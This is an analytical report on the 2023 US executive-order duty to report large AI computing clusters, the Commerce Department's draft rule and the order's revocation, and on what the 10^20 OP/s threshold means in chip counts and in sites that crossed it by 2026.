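# Computing-cluster reporting thresholds and what they could reveal about national compute stocks

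## The 2023 order on reporting computing clusters and its repeal

A computing cluster is a large group of processors connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Companies train their largest AI models on such clusters. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to require owners of very large clusters to report their existence, location and computing power. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before the department had made the requirement a permanent rule, and regular reporting never began. People outside government still have to estimate a country's AI computing capacity from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images or electricity use, each of which leaves out different information.

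Officials can count hardware more easily than any other part of AI development. A company can copy a finished model onto another machine and keep its training methods secret, but tens of thousands of chips need a building, a large power supply and a seller with a record of the sale. A list of the largest clusters also shows which companies could train a very large model, including those that have not announced one. The national total roughly measures how much AI work a country can do in a year, whether training new models or running existing ones for customers.

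An AI chip is a processor that specialises in matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Engineers state a chip's speed in operations per second (OP/s), counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. This figure is a theoretical maximum, and real jobs run well below it. It also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, peaks at about 10^15 OP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a capacity in OP/s means little without the precision. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same throughput. Figures in H100e assume 8-bit precision unless labelled otherwise. Ten thousand chips that are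 each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 make 25,000 H100e.

A country's compute stock is its total installed AI computing capacity on a given date. A cluster can be assigned to a country by its location, owner or user. For example, a cluster in Malaysia that an American cloud company owns and a Japanese developer uses could count toward Malaysia's, America's or Japan's stock. The right count depends on the purpose. A grid planner needs the count by location, while an official worried about who could train a dangerous model mostly needs the count by user.

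### The duty in section 4.2

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 covered cluster reporting in two short passages of section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2(a) set out two duties. The first applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the finished model and their safety test results.

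The second duty, in section 4.2(a)(ii), applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. This wording covered holders whether or not they built AI models, so a university or a cloud company that only rented out its machines would have had to report its cluster.

The holder had to report the existence of each cluster, its location and the total computing power available in it. An official could use these facts to add up capacity by owner and location, but could not tell who was using the machines. In section 4.2(c), Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, if those models could help with malicious cyber activity. He based that part on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.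 The rules would have covered only foreign customers and very large training runs, so the government would not have learned from them which American developers were using whose clusters.

Section 4.2(b) of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting, including the size threshold, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary set them, the interim threshold was 10^20 OP/s at a single site with fast networking, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. The order set no timetable or formula for the updates. Each new generation of chips reaches a given OP/s threshold with fewer machines, so the number of reports would have depended heavily on how often Commerce updated it.

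Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report. Companies had no duty to report until the Secretary imposed that requirement.

### A survey, a draft rule and a revocation

The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also administers export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey, which it described later that year in the preamble to its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The survey collected information under all of section 4.2(a), including the part on clusters, but BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

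The survey's list of recipients was poorly suited to counting clusters. If BIS kept to its own description of the survey, a cloud company that owned a huge cluster but trained no large model of its own was covered by the order but not surveyed. The survey's coverage (the share of the true stock that it captured) also depended on BIS knowing in advance whom to ask. Neither problem matters much for the narrower purpose of learning what the leading developers had.

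BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release announcing its proposed rule of 11 September 2024. The rule would have required every US person with a model or cluster above the limits to report each quarter, whether or not BIS already knew of them. Companies that had already answered the survey completely would have reported only additions and changes. BIS kept the order's figure of 10^20 OP/s, asked for views on the limits, and accepted public comments until 11 October.

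Trump revoked the order 101 days after that deadline, and BIS never made the rule final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but it relies on a copy from November 2024, two months before the revocation. Even if the proposed rule was never formally withdrawn, the presidential instruction that prompted it is no longer in force.

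BIS published no total from the January survey in the preamble or the press release. The closest figure is an estimate in the preamble that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models and clusters, which BIS did not tie to the survey. The lower bound of zero is odd, because BIS had put compulsory questions to the leading developers seven months earlier. Perhaps BIS kept the range vague to avoid revealing anything about any respondent, since the law authorizing the survey also restricts what it may publish.

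### The Defense Production Act

That law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President broad powers to influence private industry in the interest of national defence. Its better-known uses rely on other parts of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to put vaccine contracts ahead of other orders, and how Biden later used it to finance producers of munitions and strategic materials.

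Section 705 of the Act authorises the President to obtain reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and premises, and to take sworn testimony. The authority expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the authority to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. BIS regularly surveys industries that matter to the armed forces.

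In its draft, BIS made little use of the stronger powers. It planned to ask follow-up questions and send back incomplete answers, but the proposed section included no inspections, so the capacity figures would have come from the companies themselves. This is less of a problem with companies that have nothing to hide, since they know exactly how many chips they have, than with owners who prefer not to report at all.

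As BIS describes it in the Federal Register, section 705(d) of the Act also prohibits officials from publishing or disclosing business-confidential answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS promised to apply this protection to everything companies submitted under the rule.

The government would have known the capacity of each large cluster, but the clause would have kept outside researchers from using the reports to estimate the national stock or check their existing estimates. BIS might have been able to publish a national total without naming any company, but with so few respondents, even a total would have revealed a good deal, because each company could have subtracted its own capacity to find its rivals' combined capacity.

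Section 705 lapses unless Congress periodically renews the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that have no expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew it in time, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, records a lapse from October to November 2025. In November Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026. In December it extended the Act to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence authorisation law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports.

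The latest renewal came with a stopgap budget law, H.R. 6500. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text of 2 August 2026, moves the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026. The Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* reproduces the House debate on the Senate's version, which included the division of extensions. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A trade paper's summary of the signed law, The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), includes defence production among the authorities that Congress extended. The power to demand reports is therefore in force as of October 2026, with about two months left.

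A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, is pending and would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

BIS no longer has instructions to ask about clusters. On the face of the statute, though, a president could have BIS send another survey under section 705 without any new law, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act. A president was able to end the 2023 duty with one signature because it had been created by executive order, and a future duty created the same way would be just as easy to end. Reports that stopped and started with each administration would be a poor record of how the national compute stock grows.

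### Objections and replies

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, and a company might reasonably question whether it covers commercial data centres in peacetime. Other uses of the Act have drawn broader objections. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of it to expand clean-energy production, and that some analysts think activities under the Act distort markets unnecessarily. Those complaints are about subsidies and compulsory priorities. The market-distortion argument applies only weakly to a reporting duty, which neither moves money nor puts one customer ahead of another, but the question of the Act's legal reach remains.

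BIS answered it with an argument about the industrial base, meaning the companies that supply the armed forces. The Act's definition of "national defense" covers homeland security, critical infrastructure assistance to other countries and space as well as military production, and it isn't limited to wartime. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to make their equipment more manoeuvrable and accurate, while makers of sensors use it to filter noise and security companies use it to detect attacks faster. Large general-purpose models could improve all of these products further, and BIS said that other countries are working to build such models into their own defences, so American suppliers will need to do the same to stay competitive. It concluded that the government must know how many US companies are developing these models, plan to, or have the hardware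 to do so, in order to judge whether it should stimulate development.

Nearly all of this argument is about models, and computing hardware appears only as one item in the list of things the government needs to know. Yet the case for collecting information on hardware is arguably the most convincing part, because industrial surveys are ordinarily used to find out how much productive capacity an industry has. A permanent reporting duty is harder to justify than a survey. Section 705 mentions "industry studies", and a study normally ends, whereas quarterly reports would have continued for as long as a company stayed above the limits. BIS wrote that the AI industry needed an "ongoing assessment", and it could point to the general wording of section 705, which allows the government to require reports and record-keeping. That wording is broad enough to make BIS's reading plausible, but the revocation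 left the question unresolved.

BIS estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, or the working time of two or three full-time employees. If 15 companies shared it equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. The estimate covers reports on models and safety tests as well as clusters, so a company that only had to report the location and size of its clusters would presumably have spent a small part of that time. BIS also observed that all of the companies above the limits were well-resourced technology firms.

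The estimate could have gone out of date quickly, because BIS expected the number of reporting companies to rise as AI spread. BIS replied that the Secretary would update the limits, which might keep the number down. But if officials raise the limit whenever too many companies cross it, the paperwork stays light while clusters between the old and new limits drop out of the count. A limit adjusted this way may suit monitoring of the few largest developers, but it is a bad one for measuring the national compute stock.

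Collecting the reports in one place also creates a security risk, because a single file with the location and capacity of every very large AI cluster in the country would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, a saboteur or a competitor. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Its main safeguard was the confidentiality clause, which restricts officials from publishing the information or giving it to a competitor who requests it, but does not prevent a break-in. BIS had not settled on its storage arrangements when it published the draft, which had companies send their first notifications by email. The risk is smaller for the cluster data alone than for the full set of reports, because large buildings are hard to hide anyway, whereas the safety-test results and security measures in the same files would have given an attacker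 information that can't be obtained from photographs.

### What commenters asked for

At least two of the groups that answered BIS's request for comments wanted it to collect more information. One was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. Hamza Chaudhry (2024) wrote its response, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. His proposals on models included a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected behaviour and a confidential channel for employees, and his proposals on hardware went further than anything in the draft.

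Chaudhry asked BIS to create a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States, listing the individual GPUs in each. He also wanted three groups to report to BIS. Chip-makers would report large purchases and name the buyers. Data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips and their total computing power, and would keep the figures up to date. AI developers would report the hardware they used for any training run above the limit. Companies that held clusters would also report any resale of a significant number of chips, so that BIS could trace the hardware to its next owner.

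Chaudhry argued for extending reporting beyond developers because they often do not own or directly control the chips they train on. This would have greatly improved measurement. Data centres would have reported chips by location, purchase records would have shown them by owner, and developers would have reported at least some of them by user, for the biggest training runs. BIS could also have compared these sources to find gaps that the companies' quarterly reports on their own clusters could not reveal. For example, if chip-makers had reported selling a million chips to US buyers and data centres had accounted for 700,000, BIS would have known to look for the other 300,000.

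The registry would have left out chips in clusters below the order's interim threshold of 10^20 OP/s, which Chaudhry used to define a large aggregation. His separate request for chip counts from data centres had no stated minimum size and is more useful for a national total. But if BIS had applied it to every data centre with AI chips, it would have taken far more than 5,000 hours a year and made the sensitive file longer.

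Chaudhry proposed adding checks on the chips themselves at a later stage. Hardware and software features would report a chip's general location and could record how its owner had used it, and BIS would compare the results with the companies' statements. He wrote that much current and upcoming hardware could already establish its location. He considered this second cross-check more robust than the first, the comparison between developers, chip-makers and cloud operators, because a chip can change hands several times until it can no longer be traced through paper records.

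The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was more concerned with who may report and who may see the reports. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended letting individual employees and third parties report voluntarily. It also recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule when something changed fast, because a quarterly report might miss rapid breakthroughs in models. For clusters, voluntary reporting looks more valuable than reporting outside the schedule. A contractor or an employee could have told BIS about a site that its owner had not reported, and the draft rule had no other obvious way of finding one.

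IAPS also wanted BIS to share safety and security information with other bodies under clear criteria, and perhaps to become a clearing house that sorts reports and passes them on. Wider sharing would let more people act on a report, but it would conflict with the promise of confidentiality by creating more places from which the list of clusters could leak. To address this, IAPS proposed setting guidance on which bodies should receive what, and tagging groups of reports for particular recipients for a fixed period. BIS could then have given a grid regulator the locations and capacities of clusters without handing over any company's safety tests.

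## What counted as a cluster above 10^20 operations per second

The definition of a large cluster would have determined which machines appeared in the reports to BIS. In the proposed rule, BIS kept the order's figure of 10^20 OP/s but changed most of the conditions around it. The table compares the Federal Register texts of the order and the proposed rule.

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
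|---|---|---|
| Place | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | none |
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 OP/s "for training AI" | more than 10^20 OP/s "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | not mentioned | two operations |
| Precision | not mentioned | not mentioned |

### Which machines belong together

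Both definitions start from a set of machines that are "transitively connected". Two machines belong to the same cluster if an unbroken chain of fast links runs between them, even if no cable joins them directly. One can picture each machine as a dot and each sufficiently fast link as a line. Every group of dots that the lines hold together is one cluster, and its capacity is

C = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

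where n₁ is the number of chips of one type, p₁ is the peak speed of that type, and so on for every type in the group. The network condition determines how many chips go into the sum. The counting rules on sparsity, multiply-accumulates and precision determine how much each chip adds.

Some recent hardware falls between the two network limits. Nvidia's (2026) datasheet for Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100, compares two four-chip systems, assuming a network connection of 200 Gbit/s per chip for the older one and 400 Gbit/s per chip for the newer one. Measured per chip, both systems exceed the order's limit, but only the newer one exceeds BIS's. However, neither definition specifies where to measure, and four chips with 200 Gbit/s each give their machine 800 Gbit/s in total, well over both limits.

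Whether BIS measures link speed chip by chip can decide whether a site must be reported. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, with links inside the rack that run far above 300 Gbit/s. One rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 OP/s at 8 bits, so 278 racks reach the threshold. If the owner connected the racks to each other at only 200 Gbit/s per chip, and BIS measured chip by chip, the site would count as 278 separate clusters, each far too small to report. Training one model across all the racks would be slower, but an owner who mostly ran finished models might hardly notice.

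### Sparsity and multiply-accumulates

BIS added "without sparsity" to exclude a doubling that manufacturers often include in advertised speeds. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero. If half the numbers in a model are zeros, in a pattern the hardware supports, the chip finishes the same calculation in half the time. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so it gains little from the doubled speed.

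Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (10^12 floating-point operations per second) with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 with 8-bit numbers, both with an asterisk. According to an H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024), the starred speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it, or 0.99 × 10^15 OP/s at 16 bits and 1.98 × 10^15 at 8 bits. Under the order, an owner could have used the advertised 8-bit speed and concluded that about 25,300 H100s reached the threshold. Under BIS's wording, the number would have been about 50,500, based on the 8-bit speed without sparsity.

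The proposed rule also settled how to count the basic step of matrix arithmetic, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Some profilers, which are programs that measure how much work software does, count it as one. An owner who counted one operation would have rated every chip at half its listed speed and concluded that it took 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold instead of 50,500. BIS chose the manufacturers' convention, so owners could have used datasheet speeds directly after removing any increase for sparsity.

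### The threshold in chips

Dividing 10^20 by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips a cluster needs to reach the threshold. The Nvidia figures below exclude sparsity.

| Chip | Chips needed at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | no speed listed |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |
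| Google Ironwood TPU | 43,300 | 21,700 | no speed listed |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | 7,900 |

Rubin is Nvidia's current generation of chips. Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, list each chip at 4 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 for training with 4-bit numbers. At the 8-bit speed, 80 racks are enough to cross the threshold. Nvidia's headline speed of 50 petaFLOPS, at which 2,000 chips would reach the threshold, doesn't count under BIS's wording, both because it assumes sparsity and because it applies to running models instead of training them.

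Performance also varies within a chip generation. Nvidia rates the original Blackwell chip at 10 petaFLOPS at 4-bit precision without sparsity, and its successor, Blackwell Ultra, at 15. About 6,700 Blackwell Ultras would therefore match 10,000 of the originals, so converting a reported number of "Blackwell chips" into operations per second would require knowing the exact model.

Google's figures require more care because the company often states speeds for whole pods, the blocks in which it connects TPUs. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, however, gives per-chip speeds for Ironwood, the seventh generation, of 2,307 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 4,614 at 8 bits. It lists 459 teraFLOPS at both precisions for the older v5p, so about 218,000 v5p chips would reach 10^20 OP/s.

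Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the speed of a pod of 9,600 eighth-generation training chips as 121 exaFLOPS, or 1.21 × 10^20 OP/s. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* specifies that this is a 4-bit speed, which works out at 12.6 petaFLOPS per chip. ITPro also describes the new chip as about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood. This appears to compare a 4-bit speed with an 8-bit one, because an Ironwood pod performs 42.5 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, and 121 divided by 42.5 is 2.8. Using that ratio to convert a mixed stock of TPUs would overstate the newer chips' performance at any single precision.

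### Neither definition fixed the precision

For Rubin, counting operations at 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the number of chips needed to reach the threshold almost ninefold, compared with a fourfold cut from replacing H100s with Rubin chips at 16 bits. The ambiguity over precision has grown since Biden signed the order, from a factor of two for the H100 and four for Blackwell.

The wording gives some guidance on which number format to use. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest speed the hardware offers, while "for AI training" limits the choice to formats that developers can train with. In 2023 that reading pointed to 8 bits, since Nvidia promoted the H100's 8-bit floating-point mode for training. For Rubin it points to 4 bits, because Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed.

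An owner who wanted to avoid being counted could argue that "for AI training" refers to how people actually train models. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (May 2025) would have supported that argument when it was published. Epoch AI tried to identify the number format used to train each of 837 notable models and succeeded for 272. It found that one 16-bit format was near the end of its rise to dominance and that 8-bit training was only emerging. If past patterns held, 8-bit training would become standard by around 2028 and 4-bit perhaps later, although training at such low precision was still prone to instability.

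That evidence is weakest for the companies the order was aimed at. Epoch AI could not determine the number format of many prominent recent models because their developers publish few details. It also noticed that early adopters of new formats tend to be among the developers using the most computing power. In 2024, an owner of 60,000 H100s could still have plausibly argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold, since it performed 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits.

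The choice of precision could also distort the totals from owners who did report. Nvidia's example of a large site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which perform 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits and 14 × 10^20 at 4 bits. The site is above the threshold at all three precisions, so its owner would have known to report it. But if two companies each owned such a site, and one stated its capacity at 16 bits and the other at 4 bits, BIS would have added the figures to get 15.6 × 10^20 OP/s. The true total is 3.2 × 10^20 at 16 bits or 28 × 10^20 at 4 bits. BIS's sum would be wrong at every precision, and the two identical sites would appear to differ almost ninefold in capacity.

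In its comments to BIS, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) noted that compute can be calculated in several ways and asked for consistent guidance based on best practice. It recommended the principles in *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The forum advises counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, because the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities.

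Counting all operations equally, regardless of bit width, works better for a finished training run than for a cluster. After a run, the developer can add up the operations it took without considering their precision. A cluster that has not run anything yet has a different maximum speed at each precision, and the principle doesn't establish which one the owner should report. If anything, it favours the 4-bit speed, since 4-bit operations count in full and the hardware can do the most of them. BIS could have solved the problem by naming a precision, but it would have had to revise that choice whenever training practice changed.

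Another remedy would be to multiply each speed by its number of bits. The H100 then scores the same at 16 and 8 bits, and Rubin scores the same at 8 and 4 bits but less than half as high at 16. That gap remains because Nvidia has improved low-precision arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that operations per second are becoming an inconsistent unit as chips diverge in their number formats, memory and networks. Some designs build a particular model architecture into the silicon. A single capacity figure works reasonably well for a stock of similar Nvidia chips, but it will work less well as the stock becomes more varied.

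### Hard cases

Two campuses with 30,000 H100s each, joined by a private fibre link, would each perform 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits. The order treats them as two clusters because they are not in a single data centre, so neither reaches 10^20. It doesn't define a data centre, so it is unclear whether two neighbouring buildings on one campus would count as one. Under the proposed rule, a link faster than 300 Gbit/s could make the two campuses one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, if a cable between campuses counts as "data center networking".

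BIS had some reason to drop the location condition, since an owner could otherwise have avoided reporting by splitting one working cluster across two sites. But its test ignored how fast a link was relative to the number of chips sharing it. A single 400 Gbit/s line between the campuses would make them count as one cluster, yet it would give each chip on one side about 13 Mbit/s, compared with 400,000 Mbit/s on a typical H100 network. The campuses could hardly train a model together over that line in the usual way.

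Taken literally, the proposed rule might have counted a big cloud company's whole fleet of data centres as one cluster, because these companies connect their sites with fibre that carries far more than 300 Gbit/s. The combined figure would have been a poor guide to which sites can train a large model, but a better measure of a country's compute stock, because it would have included small sites that fall below the threshold on their own. BIS would still have needed a separate figure for each location to exclude foreign sites from a domestic total.

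Whether the chips in one building count as one cluster also depends on who owns them and how they are networked. Suppose two companies each use half of a building's 60,000 H100s. If each brings its own machines and network, the building contains two clusters of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits, and neither company reports. If a cloud company instead owns all the machines, puts them on one network and divides them between the two customers by software, fast cables still connect all 60,000 chips. The cloud company then holds a single cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, which is above the threshold, although the chips and their users are the same.

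Rented clusters could also be counted twice or not at all. Neither document defines possession, so both the owner of a data centre and a developer that leases every chip in it for five years might reasonably think that they possess the cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its rule as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers, which suggests that it expected reports from both groups but doesn't settle which of them reports a rented cluster. BIS could easily reconcile two reports on one site if both included the address, but it would receive no report if each party left the job to the other.

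Google connects the TPUs within a pod through its own interconnect, which may or may not legally count as "data center networking". This ambiguity matters little for a single Ironwood pod, whose 9,216 chips stay below 10^20 OP/s at both listed precisions. Passing the threshold at 8 bits takes three pods, so whether a cluster counts depends on the network between them. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that Google's newer network, Virgo, has up to four times the bandwidth per chip of the previous one. ITPro reports that the TPU 8t has 400 Gbit/s per chip beyond the pod, which implies about 100 Gbit/s per chip for the older generation.

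If that inference is right, Ironwood pods meet neither network limit when BIS measures chip by chip, since even the order requires more than 100 Gbit/s. Google could then own dozens of connected pods without having a reportable cluster. But Google rents out Ironwood in virtual machines of four chips, which together have about 400 Gbit/s. If BIS measured per machine, the same pods would form one very large cluster. The TPU 8t does not raise this doubt. StorageReview reports that Virgo connects more than 134,000 of these chips within one data centre, or about 17 times the threshold at 4 bits.

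A site used only to run models would usually count as well. Both definitions refer to the theoretical maximum for training, which depends on the hardware, so an H100 cluster that only answers customers' questions has the same capacity as an identical cluster that trains models. Counting both helps in measuring a national stock, because owners can switch general-purpose chips between the two jobs. The definitions are harder to apply to chips designed mainly to run models, such as Google's TPU 8i, because an owner could argue that the chips' maximum "for AI training" is low or that nobody has established it. If more of the world's hardware becomes specialised in this way, a definition tied to training will miss a growing share of the stock.

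Finally, an owner could keep a cluster just under the limit, for example with 50,000 H100s, which perform 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits. Neither definition adds up one owner's separate clusters, so a company with ten such sites and no fast links between them would hold 500,000 H100e without having to report any. A cluster built in stages would be harder to hide because the proposed rule also covered plans for the next six months.

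Under the proposed rule, a company whose cluster was too small to report would still have had to notify BIS of any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second performs that many in a million seconds (11.6 days) at its theoretical maximum, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of the maximum. A developer who trained a leading model on a cluster slightly below the limit would therefore have had to notify BIS. A company that only rented out its chips or ran finished models would not, and it would have lost little by staying below the limit.

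### What BIS would have received

The order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. In the draft regulation, BIS replaced "possess" with "coming into possession", so a company would have had to notify BIS only in a quarter in which it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Under that wording, a cloud company that had finished a 100,000-chip cluster before the rule took effect, and planned no other, would have had nothing to report.

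BIS may not have intended this gap, since it wrote in the preamble that companies that had already developed large clusters would also have to report. CCIA also found the draft unclear about clusters that a company had reported earlier and still operated, and asked BIS to let companies affirm that such a cluster remained in operation. CCIA wanted to reduce paperwork, but its proposal would also have made the record more useful. The draft already required a company with no new activity to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop reporting until something new happened, but the company did not have to confirm that its old cluster still existed.

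A country's compute stock today equals its stock at the start, plus additions, minus removals. BIS's January 2024 survey could supply part of the opening figure, but only for the model developers that received it. The quarterly notices would have supplied additions above the threshold. Companies would not have had to file a notice because they sold or scrapped a cluster, although the preamble did mention reporting changes to earlier information. If an American company sold its cluster to another American company, the buyer would have reported coming into possession of it, and BIS might have counted it twice unless it matched the two records. After companies had spent a few years replacing old chips with new ones, a total based on additions alone would be too high.

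Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each had to cover plans for the following six months, so a cluster due in September would have appeared in both the April and July notices. The notices would have given officials information that satellite images can't provide before construction starts, but they would also have mixed planned capacity with installed capacity. Data-centre projects are often delayed, so anyone adding up the notices would have needed to know which clusters were already running.

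CCIA called the quarterly schedule too burdensome, thought BIS had vastly underestimated the work, and proposed reports once or twice a year. Twice-yearly notices with a six-month horizon would still have covered every planned cluster at least once, so BIS could have accepted that schedule and still measured the stock almost as well. Annual notices with the same horizon would have left out plans for half of each year.

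The duty to report depended more on who owned a cluster than on where it was. The draft applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and to individuals located in the United States. An American cloud company would therefore have had to report a cluster in Malaysia that it held through a branch. It is less certain whether the company would have had to report the same cluster if it held it through a Malaysian subsidiary, which is a separate company under foreign law. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, says that BIS did not mention subsidiaries. An American parent could perhaps have argued that it did not itself acquire or possess the cluster.

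The draft rule is unclear about whether it covers foreign companies in the United States. Winston & Strawn reads it as covering any person located in the country, including entities, but the definition's wording is "any person (individual)", which seems to exclude foreign entities. Many foreign owners would have reported anyway, because they operate through a company organised under US law. Foreign-owned clusters abroad were clearly outside the rule. For example, Nvidia is working with Noetra Corp. on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin chips, enough to exceed 10^20 OP/s even at 16 bits if a single network connects them. A Japanese owner would not have had to report it to BIS.

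The total of all the reports would have come closest to the compute stock that Americans own, excluding foreign subsidiaries and small clusters. To estimate the stock on US soil, BIS would have needed every cluster's location, which the draft did not guarantee it would receive. A company's first message had only to identify the planned activity. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the training of large models and its protection, the ownership and protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the results of safety tests, and other information about safety, reliability or national security. This list did not mention a cluster's location or capacity.

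The omission looks like a drafting mistake. BIS copied the topics almost word for word from the part of the order about models, and in the preamble it repeated the order's separate duty for clusters. Its list was also open-ended, so it could have asked for location and capacity without changing the rule. But BIS would have sent the questions in instructions to each company, which it could change from one quarter to the next. CCIA asked for a standard questionnaire, developed in open consultation. Stable questions would also have helped measurement, because analysts can compare two quarters only if companies answered the same questions in both.

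BIS would have learned the most by asking how many chips of each model owners had at each address on a given date. It could then have calculated capacity at any numerical precision, converted it into H100e and corrected old totals whenever it changed its method. The choice of precision would have mattered only for deciding which owners had to report.

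## How many facilities passed the threshold, 2023 to 2026

No site in the public records had reached 10^20 OP/s when Biden signed the order in October 2023. By September 2026 at least 54 had done so at 8-bit precision, 49 of them in the United States.

BIS never collected the reports that would have shown how many facilities passed the threshold, so the best available evidence is Epoch AI's site records. Epoch AI estimates most sites' capacity from their power supply and the chips their owners usually buy, though a few owners disclose their chips. Each record lists a site's capacity on a series of dates. The counts below include a site from the first date its working capacity, which excludes planned buildings, reaches 50,500 H100e (10^20 OP/s at 8 bits) or 101,000 H100e (the same threshold at 16 bits).

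The figures combine two versions of Epoch AI's data. Those for sites with a planned maximum below about 290,000 H100e are from 4 September 2026, taken from a copy by Globaia (2026). Those for larger sites are from June 2026. Some large sites may have opened between those dates, and others are missing from both versions, so all the totals are minimums.

| Date | World, 8 bits | World, 16 bits | US, 8 bits | US, 16 bits |
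|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 (order signed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 September 2024 (draft rule) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 (order revoked) | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 June 2026 | 47 | 33 | 42 | 31 |
| 4 September 2026 | 54 | 40 | 49 | 37 |

The zero for 2023 is the least certain entry, because Epoch AI thinks its data probably covers the true frontier only from 2024. Microsoft's Project Osmium in Iowa was one of the sites closest to the threshold at the time. It had about 32,700 H100s and 25,000 A100s, the previous Nvidia generation. Together they amounted to 40,600 H100e, or four-fifths of the 8-bit threshold.

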